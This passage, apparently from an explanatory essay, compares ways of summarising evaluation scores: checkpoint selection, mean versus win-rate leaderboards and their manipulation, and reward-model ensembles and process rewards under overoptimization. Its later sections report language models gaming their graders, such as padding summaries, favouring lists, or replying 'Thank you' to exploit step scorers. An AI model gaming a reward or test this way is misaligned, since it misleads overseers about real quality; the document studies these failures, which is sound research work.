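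The stated purpose of Ma and colleagues' rule is to reduce sensitivity to fluctuations, but the rule reacts only to falls. Suppose a run scores 70 at ten checkpoints in a row and then 60 and 50. A plain average of the last ten is 67. The rule moves the window back twice and gives 70, so the collapse doesn't affect the result. If the run ends with 80 and 90 instead, the window stays where it is and the rule gives 73. A long decline is ignored in the same way, because the window keeps moving back until it reaches a stretch where the scores weren't falling. The Atari proposal was designed to penalise this kind of instability.

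Ma and colleagues published the rule and say it applies to all the trained methods they compared. A mechanical rule also leaves less room for discretion than choosing a window by eye. There is some evidence that the rule didn't flatter their own method, RePro. For the smallest model on the shopping task, RePro scored 76.1% under the rule and the main baseline scored 67.2%. In a separate comparison over three seeds, they used a fixed average of the last five checkpoints, and RePro's lead was slightly larger, at 76.2% to 65.8%.

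In their results, the best score and the average sometimes disagree. On the box-pushing puzzles, a simpler variant that only adds a penalty for bad formatting has the highest best score, at 89.8% against 88.3% for RePro, but RePro leads on the average, at 81.6% against 79.2%. Ma and colleagues quote their gains on the shopping task from the averages and their gains on the other two tasks from the best checkpoints. The averages would have made those other gains look larger, so the switch seems more like inconsistency than an attempt to oversell, but it shows how easily researchers who report both summaries can switch between them.

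### Choosing on validation data

A developer who wants to release a good checkpoint and report its score honestly can divide the test material into validation data and test data. The developer compares all the checkpoints on the validation data, then runs only the best one on the test data and reports that result. Luck in the validation results can still lead the developer to pick the wrong checkpoint, but it can't inflate the reported score, because the test data had no influence on the choice. The separate test episodes that helped Echevarrieta and colleagues find good policies served as validation data.

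Zhang and colleagues had no such division for their trained policies. They ran every checkpoint on the same 100 numbered starting positions, and one reason they give for not picking the best checkpoint is that they would have been choosing it on the test data. This is easy to fix in a simulator, because generating new starting positions takes only computing time. The same principle applies to choosing settings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends tuning an agent on one group of games and then testing it on games not used for tuning.

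Language model tests are harder to divide, because good questions are scarce and a small set can rank checkpoints in the wrong order. On 36 pass-or-fail questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 8.3 points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 16 points. Suppose one checkpoint would pass 60% of all such questions and another 50%. If each is tested on a separate sample of 36, the weaker one ties or beats the stronger one roughly one time in five. With 256 tasks each, the number Ma and colleagues used, this happens about one time in a hundred.

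If the developer picks the highest-scoring of five equally good checkpoints on those 36 questions and reports that score, it will be about 10 points too high on average. Using 18 questions to pick the checkpoint and the other 18 to score it removes that bias, but widens the interval on the reported score to plus or minus 23 points. With so few questions, it is probably better to fix the checkpoint in advance and use all 36 to measure it.

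The developer also has to decide how to choose a checkpoint from the validation scores, and one option is to pick the one with the highest minimum. Suppose one checkpoint scores 80, 78 and 40 on three validation tasks, while another scores 66, 64 and 60. The first has the higher mean, 66 against 63.3, but the second has the higher minimum, and a developer who needs the system to be passable at everything would release the second. The developer can still report a mean over the test data, because the rule for choosing a checkpoint needn't match the rule for reporting its score. Choosing by the minimum prevents a checkpoint from being selected because of one very high score. It also makes the choice noisier, because an unluckily low score on one task can rule out a good checkpoint, especially when each task has only a few questions.

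Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score works only if the developer looks at the test result once. A developer who dislikes the result and then picks the second-best checkpoint has turned the test data into more validation data, and readers usually cannot tell. A fixed final checkpoint is easier to verify, provided the training budget was public beforehand.

### What an average over training describes

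Colas and colleagues' objection to averaging over different policies is strongest when performance swings widely during a run. If a robot's checkpoints alternate between closing the dishwasher every time and never closing it, their average success rate is 50%, although no checkpoint succeeds half the time. A developer who could tell the good checkpoints from the bad would release a good one, and the average would not describe the policy that the robot's owner uses.

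Agents usually try some random actions during training to learn, and an average over training includes the effect of those actions. A finished product might leave them out, so it could perform better or worse than the reported score. It could do worse because a little randomness tends to improve the score in Atari games.

The average is more useful to people who will do their own training. A lab that wants to apply the method to new data may not be able to test 20 checkpoints, especially on a physical robot, so it needs to know how good its checkpoint will be if it stops on schedule. The average is also more useful for a system that keeps learning while people use it, because its users experience the periods of poor performance too. In the humanoid maze, a lab training its own policy would want to know that the policy was still failing shortly before training ended. Someone who only downloads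 the finished policy gets the one that succeeds 86% of the time, and the average of 32.1% mostly reflects two earlier checkpoints that nobody will run.

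## The case for averaging over tasks, and for counting wins instead of points

A benchmark with many tasks gives one score per task, and most benchmarks combine these scores by taking the plain mean. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, does this. The mean is easy to compute and explain. It uses every result, so an improvement on any task counts, and luck on separate tasks partly cancels out. A model's mean also stays the same when new models join the leaderboard.

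The main flaw of averaging over tasks is that a point on one task counts the same as a point on any other. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the HELM leaderboards for language models, published a leaderboard for models that read very long inputs. It averages five tasks with different scoring methods. On one task, which checks whether the model's answer contains the right words, the 11 models scored between 0.56 and 0.88. On another, which measures how closely a model's summary of a novel matches the wording of a reference summary, they scored between 0.110 and 0.176. Moving from the worst score to the best adds 0.064 to the mean on the first task but only 0.013 on the second, so summarisation hardly affects the ranking. But a model that had memorised the reference summaries could score close to 1, which would raise its mean by about 0.17.

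### The fewest tasks that buy first place

Gordienko and colleagues measure this weakness. They take the scores on a leaderboard as given, pick one model as the target, and suppose that its developer trains it on some of the benchmark's tasks. They assume this raises the target's scores on those tasks and leaves every other score on the leaderboard unchanged. They then find the smallest number of tasks the target would have to be trained on to take first place or tie for it.

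The same problem comes up in the theory of elections, with tasks as voters and models as the candidates they rank. Training on a task is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in order, which theorists call shift bribery. The bribe costs the same however far the candidate moves, so the briber may as well buy first place.

The comparison applies to rules that use only rankings, such as mean win rate. Pairwise majority is another such rule. A model beats a rival if it scores at least as high on at least half of the tasks, and a model that beats every rival takes first place.

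Gordienko and colleagues used the link to prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every possible benchmark. This gives little protection in practice. A computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible sets in a benchmark with 24 tasks, and standard optimisation software found the exact answer for every model they studied.

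A small example shows how the rules differ. The target starts out losing to both rivals on every task, and training on a task raises its score on that task to 100.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 50 | 0% |
| Rival A | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 70% |
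| Rival B | 55 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 80% |

Under the mean, let m be the number of tasks and Δ the gap between the best rival's mean and the target's. The target has to gain m × Δ points in total, here 5 × 14 = 70. The developer sorts the tasks by how much the target could gain on each, G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ ... ≥ Gₘ, and trains on the first k, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

G₁ + G₂ + ... + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

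The possible gains are 80, 50, 50, 50 and 50. The first alone raises the target's mean to 60, ahead of B's 58.

Under the median, the number to beat is the highest median among the rivals, which is 60. The target reaches it once half of its scores, rounding up, are at least 60. If N of its scores are already that high, the developer needs

k = max(0, ⌈m/2⌉ − N)

tasks, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. (With an even number of tasks, Gordienko and colleagues use the higher of the two middle scores.) The target has no score of 60 or more, so it needs three tasks. The size of a gain makes no difference beyond the threshold, so the 80 points available on the first task are worth no more than the 50 available on any other.

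Under mean win rate, the target can win up to ten comparisons, two on each task. It starts with none, and B starts with eight. Each trained task gives the target two wins and takes one from B, so the target trails six to four after two tasks and leads six to five after three. Pairwise majority also requires three tasks, because the target has to match or beat each rival on three of the five.

On the long-input leaderboard, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout came eighth with a mean score of 0.469, although its summarisation score of 0.176 was the highest. Raising that score to 1 would lift its mean to 0.634, above the 0.588 of the leader, GPT-4.1. The same change would not raise Scout's mean win rate, because it already beats every rival at summarisation. To reach first place by that measure, Meta would have to train Scout on three of the other four tasks.

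### Two real benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues ran the calculation on MMLU, using HELM's scores for 22 models. They also ran it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, using scores for 4,507 models from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They treated each model in turn as the target and assumed that training raised a task's score to 100%. The "typical" figures in the table are medians across all the target models.

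| Rule | MMLU, typical number of subjects (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard, typical number of tasks (of 24) | MMLU, models needing five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard, models needing five or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 13.6% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9.1% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 4.5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 4.5% | 0.49% |

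For a typical model, mean win rate is clearly the hardest summary to manipulate. One reason is that a model with perfect scores on half of the tasks takes first place under the median or pairwise majority, however badly it does on the rest. Gaming either rule therefore never takes more than 29 subjects on MMLU or 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard. The typical model needs that maximum in three of the four combinations of rule and benchmark.

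Mean win rate has no such ceiling. Suppose the leader in a field of thousands of models has a mean win rate of 95%, and the target beats half the field on every task. Training on a task can raise the target's win rate there by at most 50 points, and it barely lowers the leader's, because the leader loses to only one more model. The target has to close an average gap of 45 points over 24 tasks, or 1,080 points in total. Even at 50 points per task, that takes 22 tasks, so the target has to come top on nearly all of them to overtake the leader.

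But most of the 4,507 models have no realistic chance of first place, and the developers with the most to gain from cheating are those whose models are already close to it. The last column of the table is therefore more relevant than the typical figures, and pairwise majority does better than mean win rate in that column. Based on the percentages, about 15 models could reach the top of BIG-Bench Hard with five tasks or fewer under pairwise majority, compared with 22 under mean win rate, 44 under the mean and 47 under the median. The confidence intervals for pairwise majority and mean win rate overlap, and their order reverses at ten tasks or fewer, where the shares are 6.2% for pairwise majority, 3.4% for mean win rate and 19.3% for the mean.

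On MMLU, 4.5% is one model out of 22, and that model must be the existing leader, which needs no training. Two more models qualify under the mean and one more under the median. These small counts are weak evidence about the models near the top, and the 95% interval for the mean's 13.6% runs from 0% to 32%.

The mean does poorly partly because of how much room the models have to improve. Gordienko and colleagues also divided each count by a reference number that accounts for this. For the mean, it is the number of tasks the developer would need if the target could gain its average possible amount on every task. The mean then scores 0.57 on MMLU and 0.81 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 0.90 and 0.92 for mean win rate. The reference number differs for each rule, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the mean is not much worse than mean win rate on BIG-Bench Hard.

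The results also depend on the assumption that training produces perfect scores. In the small example, if training raised a task's score only to 65, the possible gains would be 45, 15, 15, 15 and 15, and gaming the mean would require training on three tasks, the same as for the other rules. A cautious cheat might well stop near 65, because a jump from 20 to 100 on a task where the best rivals score 60 would look suspicious. The mean is easiest to game when a developer, or an agent that has found an answer key, is willing to post an implausible score on one task.

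Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since leaked data may raise scores only partly and may lower them on other tasks. In their headline counts, they also treat every task as taking the same effort to train on. They argue that needing more tasks makes cheating harder and more likely to be detected, which is reasonable if a developer collects the tasks one by one. But MMLU's 57 subjects come as a single dataset. A developer who trains on a leaked copy has probably trained on all of them, in which case no way of combining the scores offers any protection.

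### Wins depend on who else is listed

Early versions of HELM used mean win rate because their metrics had different scales, not to prevent cheating. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had to combine exact-match accuracy, measures of overlapping words and a translation score. They thought it dubious to average such different numbers, whereas a win means the same thing on any scale. They acknowledged that a mean win rate can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on which models are compared.

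This dependence allows a different kind of manipulation. In the small example, B leads A in mean win rate by 80% to 70%. Suppose A's developer also submits a slightly worse copy that scores one point less than A on every task. A beats the copy on all five tasks, but B beats it on only three. A's mean win rate rises to 80% and B's falls to 73%, so A takes the lead although neither model has improved. Their mean scores stay at 57 and 58.

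Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found a real case of this in HELM. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, changed places depending on whether a weaker Cohere model was on the list. They point out that a developer could push a model to the top by submitting many near-copies of it with one wrong sentence in each scenario (HELM's word for a task). They didn't expect anyone to do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident, because companies often release a new model in several sizes and the smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest one.

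How well mean win rate protects against training on the tasks also depends on which models are listed. If 97 more models joined the small example, all scoring 52 on every task, the target would need to train on all five tasks under mean win rate instead of three, while the counts for the other rules wouldn't change. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is therefore high partly because that leaderboard has thousands of models, although keeping only the best model from each of the 718 accounts lowered it only from 22 tasks to 21.

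Counting wins also exaggerates tiny differences. On one task of the long-input leaderboard, which tests whether a model can find one of several similar passages in a long conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, Llama 4 Maverick 0.215, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.216 and Palmyra X5 0.256. Each step up this list adds one win out of ten, but the first two steps add only 0.0002 each to the five-task mean, and the third adds 0.008. The task has only 100 questions, so a gap of 0.001 is almost certainly noise. When models are this close, a developer who reruns the test and keeps a lucky result can gain several places under mean win rate but almost nothing under the mean.

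These differences are large enough to reorder the leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini ranks second by mean score and Maverick fifth. They swap places when ranked by mean win rate, calculated from the same published scores, with Maverick at 74% and GPT-4.1 mini at 66%.

In March 2025 HELM switched from win rates to mean scores for its new Capabilities leaderboard. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it did so because win rates depend on the set of models compared and are sensitive to small variations. Stanford CRFM's later leaderboards for long inputs (September 2025) and Arabic (December 2025) also used the mean. The change made scores comparable over time, but it brought back the original problem of mixed scales, as the summarisation task shows. Gordienko and colleagues also consider resistance to training on the test, which favours win rates.

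Pairwise majority avoids both problems caused by the list of models. B beats A on three of the five tasks, however many copies of A are added. But pairwise majority can produce a cycle in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, which leaves no winner. No cycle affected first place on either benchmark in the study. Pairwise majority also gives a ranking but no score, so it can't show how much better this year's models are than last year's. Like mean win rate, it counts a lead of 0.001 on a task as a full win.

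### Copied tasks and copied models

Someone who controls the list of tasks can change the ranking without modifying any model. In the small example, listing task 1 twice ties A with B under all four rules, and listing it three times puts A ahead under all four, with a mean of 57.9 to B's 57.1. A company choosing tests for its launch table can get a similar effect by including three that measure nearly the same skill.

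In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) formally require that adding redundant copies of a task or a model make no difference. The plain mean fails this requirement, and so does Elo, a chess rating system that Chatbot Arena has also used. Under Elo, a player's rating can rise when more copies of an opponent it beats are added. If rock, paper and scissors all play one another, they get equal ratings. Adding a second pair of scissors raises rock's rating above paper's, because rock then wins two of its three matches and paper wins only one.

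*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) informally defines a clone as an agent that mimics another agent's preferences and doesn't change the other agents' relative rankings on any task.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which uses a game to set the weights of the tasks. One player picks a model and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If there are several equilibria, the rule uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. The probabilities for the tasks become their weights, and each model's rating is its weighted average score.

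In the small example, tasks 1 and 4 favour A, and the other three favour B. The equilibrium gives each group half of the weight, so A and B tie at 57.5. B led under the plain mean only because it had three favourable tasks instead of two. If somebody lists task 1 again, the copies share their group's half of the weight and the ratings stay the same, so a benchmark can include every available task without anyone removing duplicates.

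*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium in Nash averaging may put its weight on just a few tasks and so ignore most of the data. It adds that a rule unaffected by copies of a task leaves no way to give an important task extra weight. Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari games and found that human players tied with the best agents. They took this to suggest that agents had not yet surpassed human performance, but a reader who cares about the typical game could reasonably reject that conclusion.

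Immunity to copies also doesn't protect against training on the test. If the target in the small example trains on task 1 and scores 100 there, that task's equilibrium weight falls from 25% to 15%, and all three models tie at 57.5. Training on one task is enough for the target to share first place, as it was under the mean.

Nash averaging covers games between two players whose interests are directly opposed. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a rating that adding clones doesn't change, even in games that can have more players and partly shared interests. An earlier extension of Nash averaging to such games doesn't guarantee this, according to the paper.

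These methods detect copies from the scores, while *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) detects them from written descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the set, including itself. The similarity is 1 for the benchmark itself and for any exact copy, and close to 0 for anything unrelated. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1. If somebody adds four exact copies of it, each of the five has a weight of 1/5, so together they still count once.

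Lin and Lin tested this on scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they added four copies of it and refitted the ranking. On average, a configuration moved by 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight and by 0.63 places with the new weights. Some configurations moved much further, including one that moved 44 places even with the new weights. The new weights predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation about as well as equal weights did.

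The benefit disappeared when few developers reported the copies. When each copy had scores for only a quarter of the configurations scored on the original benchmark, the average movement was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. If a configuration has a score on the original but none on the copies, that benchmark gets only a fifth of its intended weight. This matters for published scores because developers choose which benchmarks to report, and only about 10% of the possible scores in the collection existed. Lin and Lin fixed the problem by calculating the weights separately for each configuration, using only the benchmarks it has scores for, which reduced the average movement in the same test to 0.15 places.

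Descriptions are easier to manipulate than scores. When Lin and Lin reworded the descriptions of the copies, the average movement under their first set of weights rose from 0.63 to 0.96 places, still about half the movement under equal weights. But they were paraphrasing, whereas someone who wanted a duplicate to count in full would try to describe it as a test of something else.

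## The case for the worst score, as tested on reward models

Training a language model against an automatic grader can lead the grader to overrate it even if nobody intends this, whereas training a model on a leaderboard's tasks takes a deliberate decision. The training algorithm samples many responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it tends to find errors in the grader that raise scores. This makes such training a hard test of any rule for combining scores, and researchers have used it to compare the worst score with the mean.

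The grader is usually a reward model. A lab shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and trains a model to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The lab can then use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n responses from a language model, which is called best-of-n sampling, or to train the language model to write higher-scoring responses through reinforcement learning.

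### Rising scores and falling quality

Tracking true quality through a long training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

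They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting value at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

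The table shows the best-of-n curve for made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses per prompt | Distance d | Gain in true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout the table, roughly in proportion to d. Anyone relying on it would choose the best of 22,000 responses, which is no better than the best of six.

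Choosing a checkpoint by its proxy score has the same problem. The distance from the starting model grows throughout reinforcement learning, so the checkpoint with the highest proxy score is often the last one, which may be far past the peak in gold score. Testing the checkpoints on new prompts doesn't help if the same reward model scores them. Many labs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this only acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

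Random error can't explain the decline. If true quality and the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality would on average rise half as fast as the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

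Dai, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They called a response "supported" if the reward model's training data made every word choice in it possible. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

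Collecting more human comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range, though ln M fitted almost as well. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that no way of using the comparisons can make the gain grow faster than √(ln M). The square root of a logarithm also appears in the selection bias of a best-of-n score, and the paper likens reward optimisation to picking the highest of many random draws with imperfect information.

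Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, when GPT-4 judged quality.

### Three ways to combine several graders

A reward model may have errors that training can exploit, but other reward models might not share them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained groups of five reward models, called ensembles, on identical data with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

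Suppose three reward models score a response 2, 2 and 9. The mean is 4.33 and the minimum is 2. The squared distances from the mean are 5.44, 5.44 and 21.78, so the variance is 10.89. With λ at 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for their main best-of-n results, the penalised score is 4.33 − 0.5 × 10.89 = −1.11. The table compares this response, A, with two on which the reward models agree.

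| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 9 | 4.33 | 2 | −1.11 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean ranks A first, so if the 9 is an error, training will still produce more responses like A. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank B first, but they treat the 9 differently. Under the minimum, A's result would be the same with a third score of 90, so training gains nothing by raising that score. Under the variance penalty, A would do best with a third score of 3.5, and any higher score would lower its result. The penalty is the stronger deterrent, but it also ranks C above A, although all three reward models scored A higher. The minimum can't do this, because a response that beats another on every score also has the higher minimum.

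Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each reward model's score, and β is a constant that sets how cautious the rule is. As β shrinks towards zero the result approaches the minimum, and as β grows it approaches the mean. Response A scores 2.41 when β is 1 and 3.45 when β is 5. The variance penalty comes from keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion, which gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1. The full formula ranks A above C when β is 1, so the odd ranking in the table comes from the approximation. The approximation breaks down when the reward models disagree widely, which is when caution matters most.

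Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main results had 44 million. In half the experiments, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree on about that share. They optimised both by picking the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt and by running 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

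With best-of-n sampling, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the average single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean overoptimized, and only with noisy labels.

All of them worked less well under reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty on distance from the starting model. A weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 and performed considerably worse as a result.

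Disagreement among the five reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had led to more responses that some reward models scored much higher than others. Four reward models did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

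### Errors that all the graders share

The minimum gives good protection as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the response. This condition may be easier to meet with Coste and colleagues' synthetic labels than in practice, because random mislabelling doesn't favour any particular kind of response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

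Eisenstein and colleagues tested two sources of variety among reward models, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from preferences and becomes a reward model. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

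On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on comparing summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining shared more of their errors and overrated each other's top choices.

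Varying the pretraining produces a better ensemble but takes much more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a summary chosen by best-of-n sampling beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model. When they chose summaries with the largest reward models they ensembled, the rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for the mean of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for the mean of five that differed in pretraining. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning in their ensembles.

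Even the better ensembles didn't stop several bad habits during reinforcement learning:

- When the goal was helpful answers, the share written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- When the goal was good summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

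Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits under the mean score, but the minimum score could not have prevented an error that all five reward models share. If all five give a bloated summary a 9, the minimum is also 9. The minimum might have limited the share of lists somewhat, since only three of the five reward models pushed it to about 50% when used alone.

They also compared the rules directly in best-of-n sampling. The differences were small, and the mean was usually at or near the top. They judged the minimum worse overall, although it slightly beat the mean with smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries. Together with Coste and colleagues' results, this suggests that the minimum helps when individual reward models are noisy and make different mistakes, and loses its advantage as they become more accurate or more alike.

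*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that looking for disagreement between graders doesn't reveal errors they share. Each score is the response's true quality plus that grader's error. If the true quality were 3 points lower and every grader's error 3 points higher, the scores would be the same. Three scores of 7 could therefore mean a response worth 7 that all three graders judged correctly, or a response worth 4 that they all overrated by 3. No rule based only on these scores, including the mean, the minimum and the variance, could tell the two cases apart.

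Shared errors also limit how much adding graders helps. If J graders have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent graders. Afrin and Shihab estimated that ensembles of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.55. At that correlation, a hundred graders would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

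Searching through more responses then makes the remaining error worse, much as extra runs increase selection bias. Afrin and Shihab use the same √(2 ln n) formula to show that the expected overstatement, apart from any fixed offset, is at most 2.6 times the typical size of the ensemble's error for 32 responses and 4.3 times for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

Without further assumptions, detecting an error that all the graders share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a check against a known answer. The outside measure has errors too, and these look exactly like an error shared by all the graders. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors. They calculate each grader's apparent error against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of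 results, so that the measures' errors cancel out on average.

However, good pairs are hard to find. Two reward models from different families, used as outside measures, had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Maths problems have known answers, so the rules can also be compared by how often they choose a correct one. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and used five reward models to choose one answer per problem. Going by the published rates, the minimum of the five scores chose a correct answer on 13 problems, the mean on 12 and the best single reward model on 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems, so every rule chose a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available. The difference between 12 and 13 is too small to favour the minimum over the mean,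 and choosing from 32 answers is a light test compared with a full training run.

Another approach is to combine the reward models' weights instead of their scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model containing several specialised subnetworks, then merged these into one. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better merged versions generally kept higher gold scores than four-model ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. But the merged versions' gold scores still fell somewhat after peaking, so merging did not remove the problem.

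### Scoring the steps of one solution

The choice between adding scores and taking the lowest also comes up within a single response. For maths problems, some researchers use a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds a step's score to the scores of all later steps, and makes the step more or less likely depending on the total. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this addition is the main reason training leads models to exploit process reward models.

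A wrong solution from a real training run illustrates this. Its first three steps plan the solution and score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carry out the calculation and score 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The nine scores still add up to 2.54. The total from any planning step to the end is positive, while the total from any calculation step to the end is negative. Training therefore encourages the planning and discourages the calculation, and the model learns to plan without solving anything.

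Cheng and colleagues' method, called PURE, uses the lowest score instead. In its simplest form, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, here −0.70, and any later step receives zero. This discourages all seven steps that led to the worst point and keeps long solutions from accumulating large totals. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a sum that weights low scores much more heavily.

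The table gives average scores on five maths tests for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training signal | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, added up | about 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Checks of the final answer only | 48.3 |
| Minimum, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Training with added scores collapsed at step 25, and the figure of about 30 is from step 80. The model ended up worse than it started, which is strong evidence against adding scores. The last row's lead over the minimum alone is less certain, because most of it comes from a single test of 40 questions, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Across the other four tests, the two averages differ by less than a point.

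Except for the one for added scores, the table's figures for the trained models also come from the best saved checkpoint. This matters because the minimum only delayed the gaming. At about training step 270 of the run that relied on the minimum alone, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues could see this because they recorded the correct answers without using them for training.

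By then, the model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it gave these empty steps high scores. Adding a good step can raise a sum but never a minimum, so using the minimum doesn't reward padding. But leaving out a step can never lower the minimum and may raise it, which is consistent with these short and empty replies. If the nine-step solution had stopped after the planning, its lowest score would have risen from −0.70 to 0.75.

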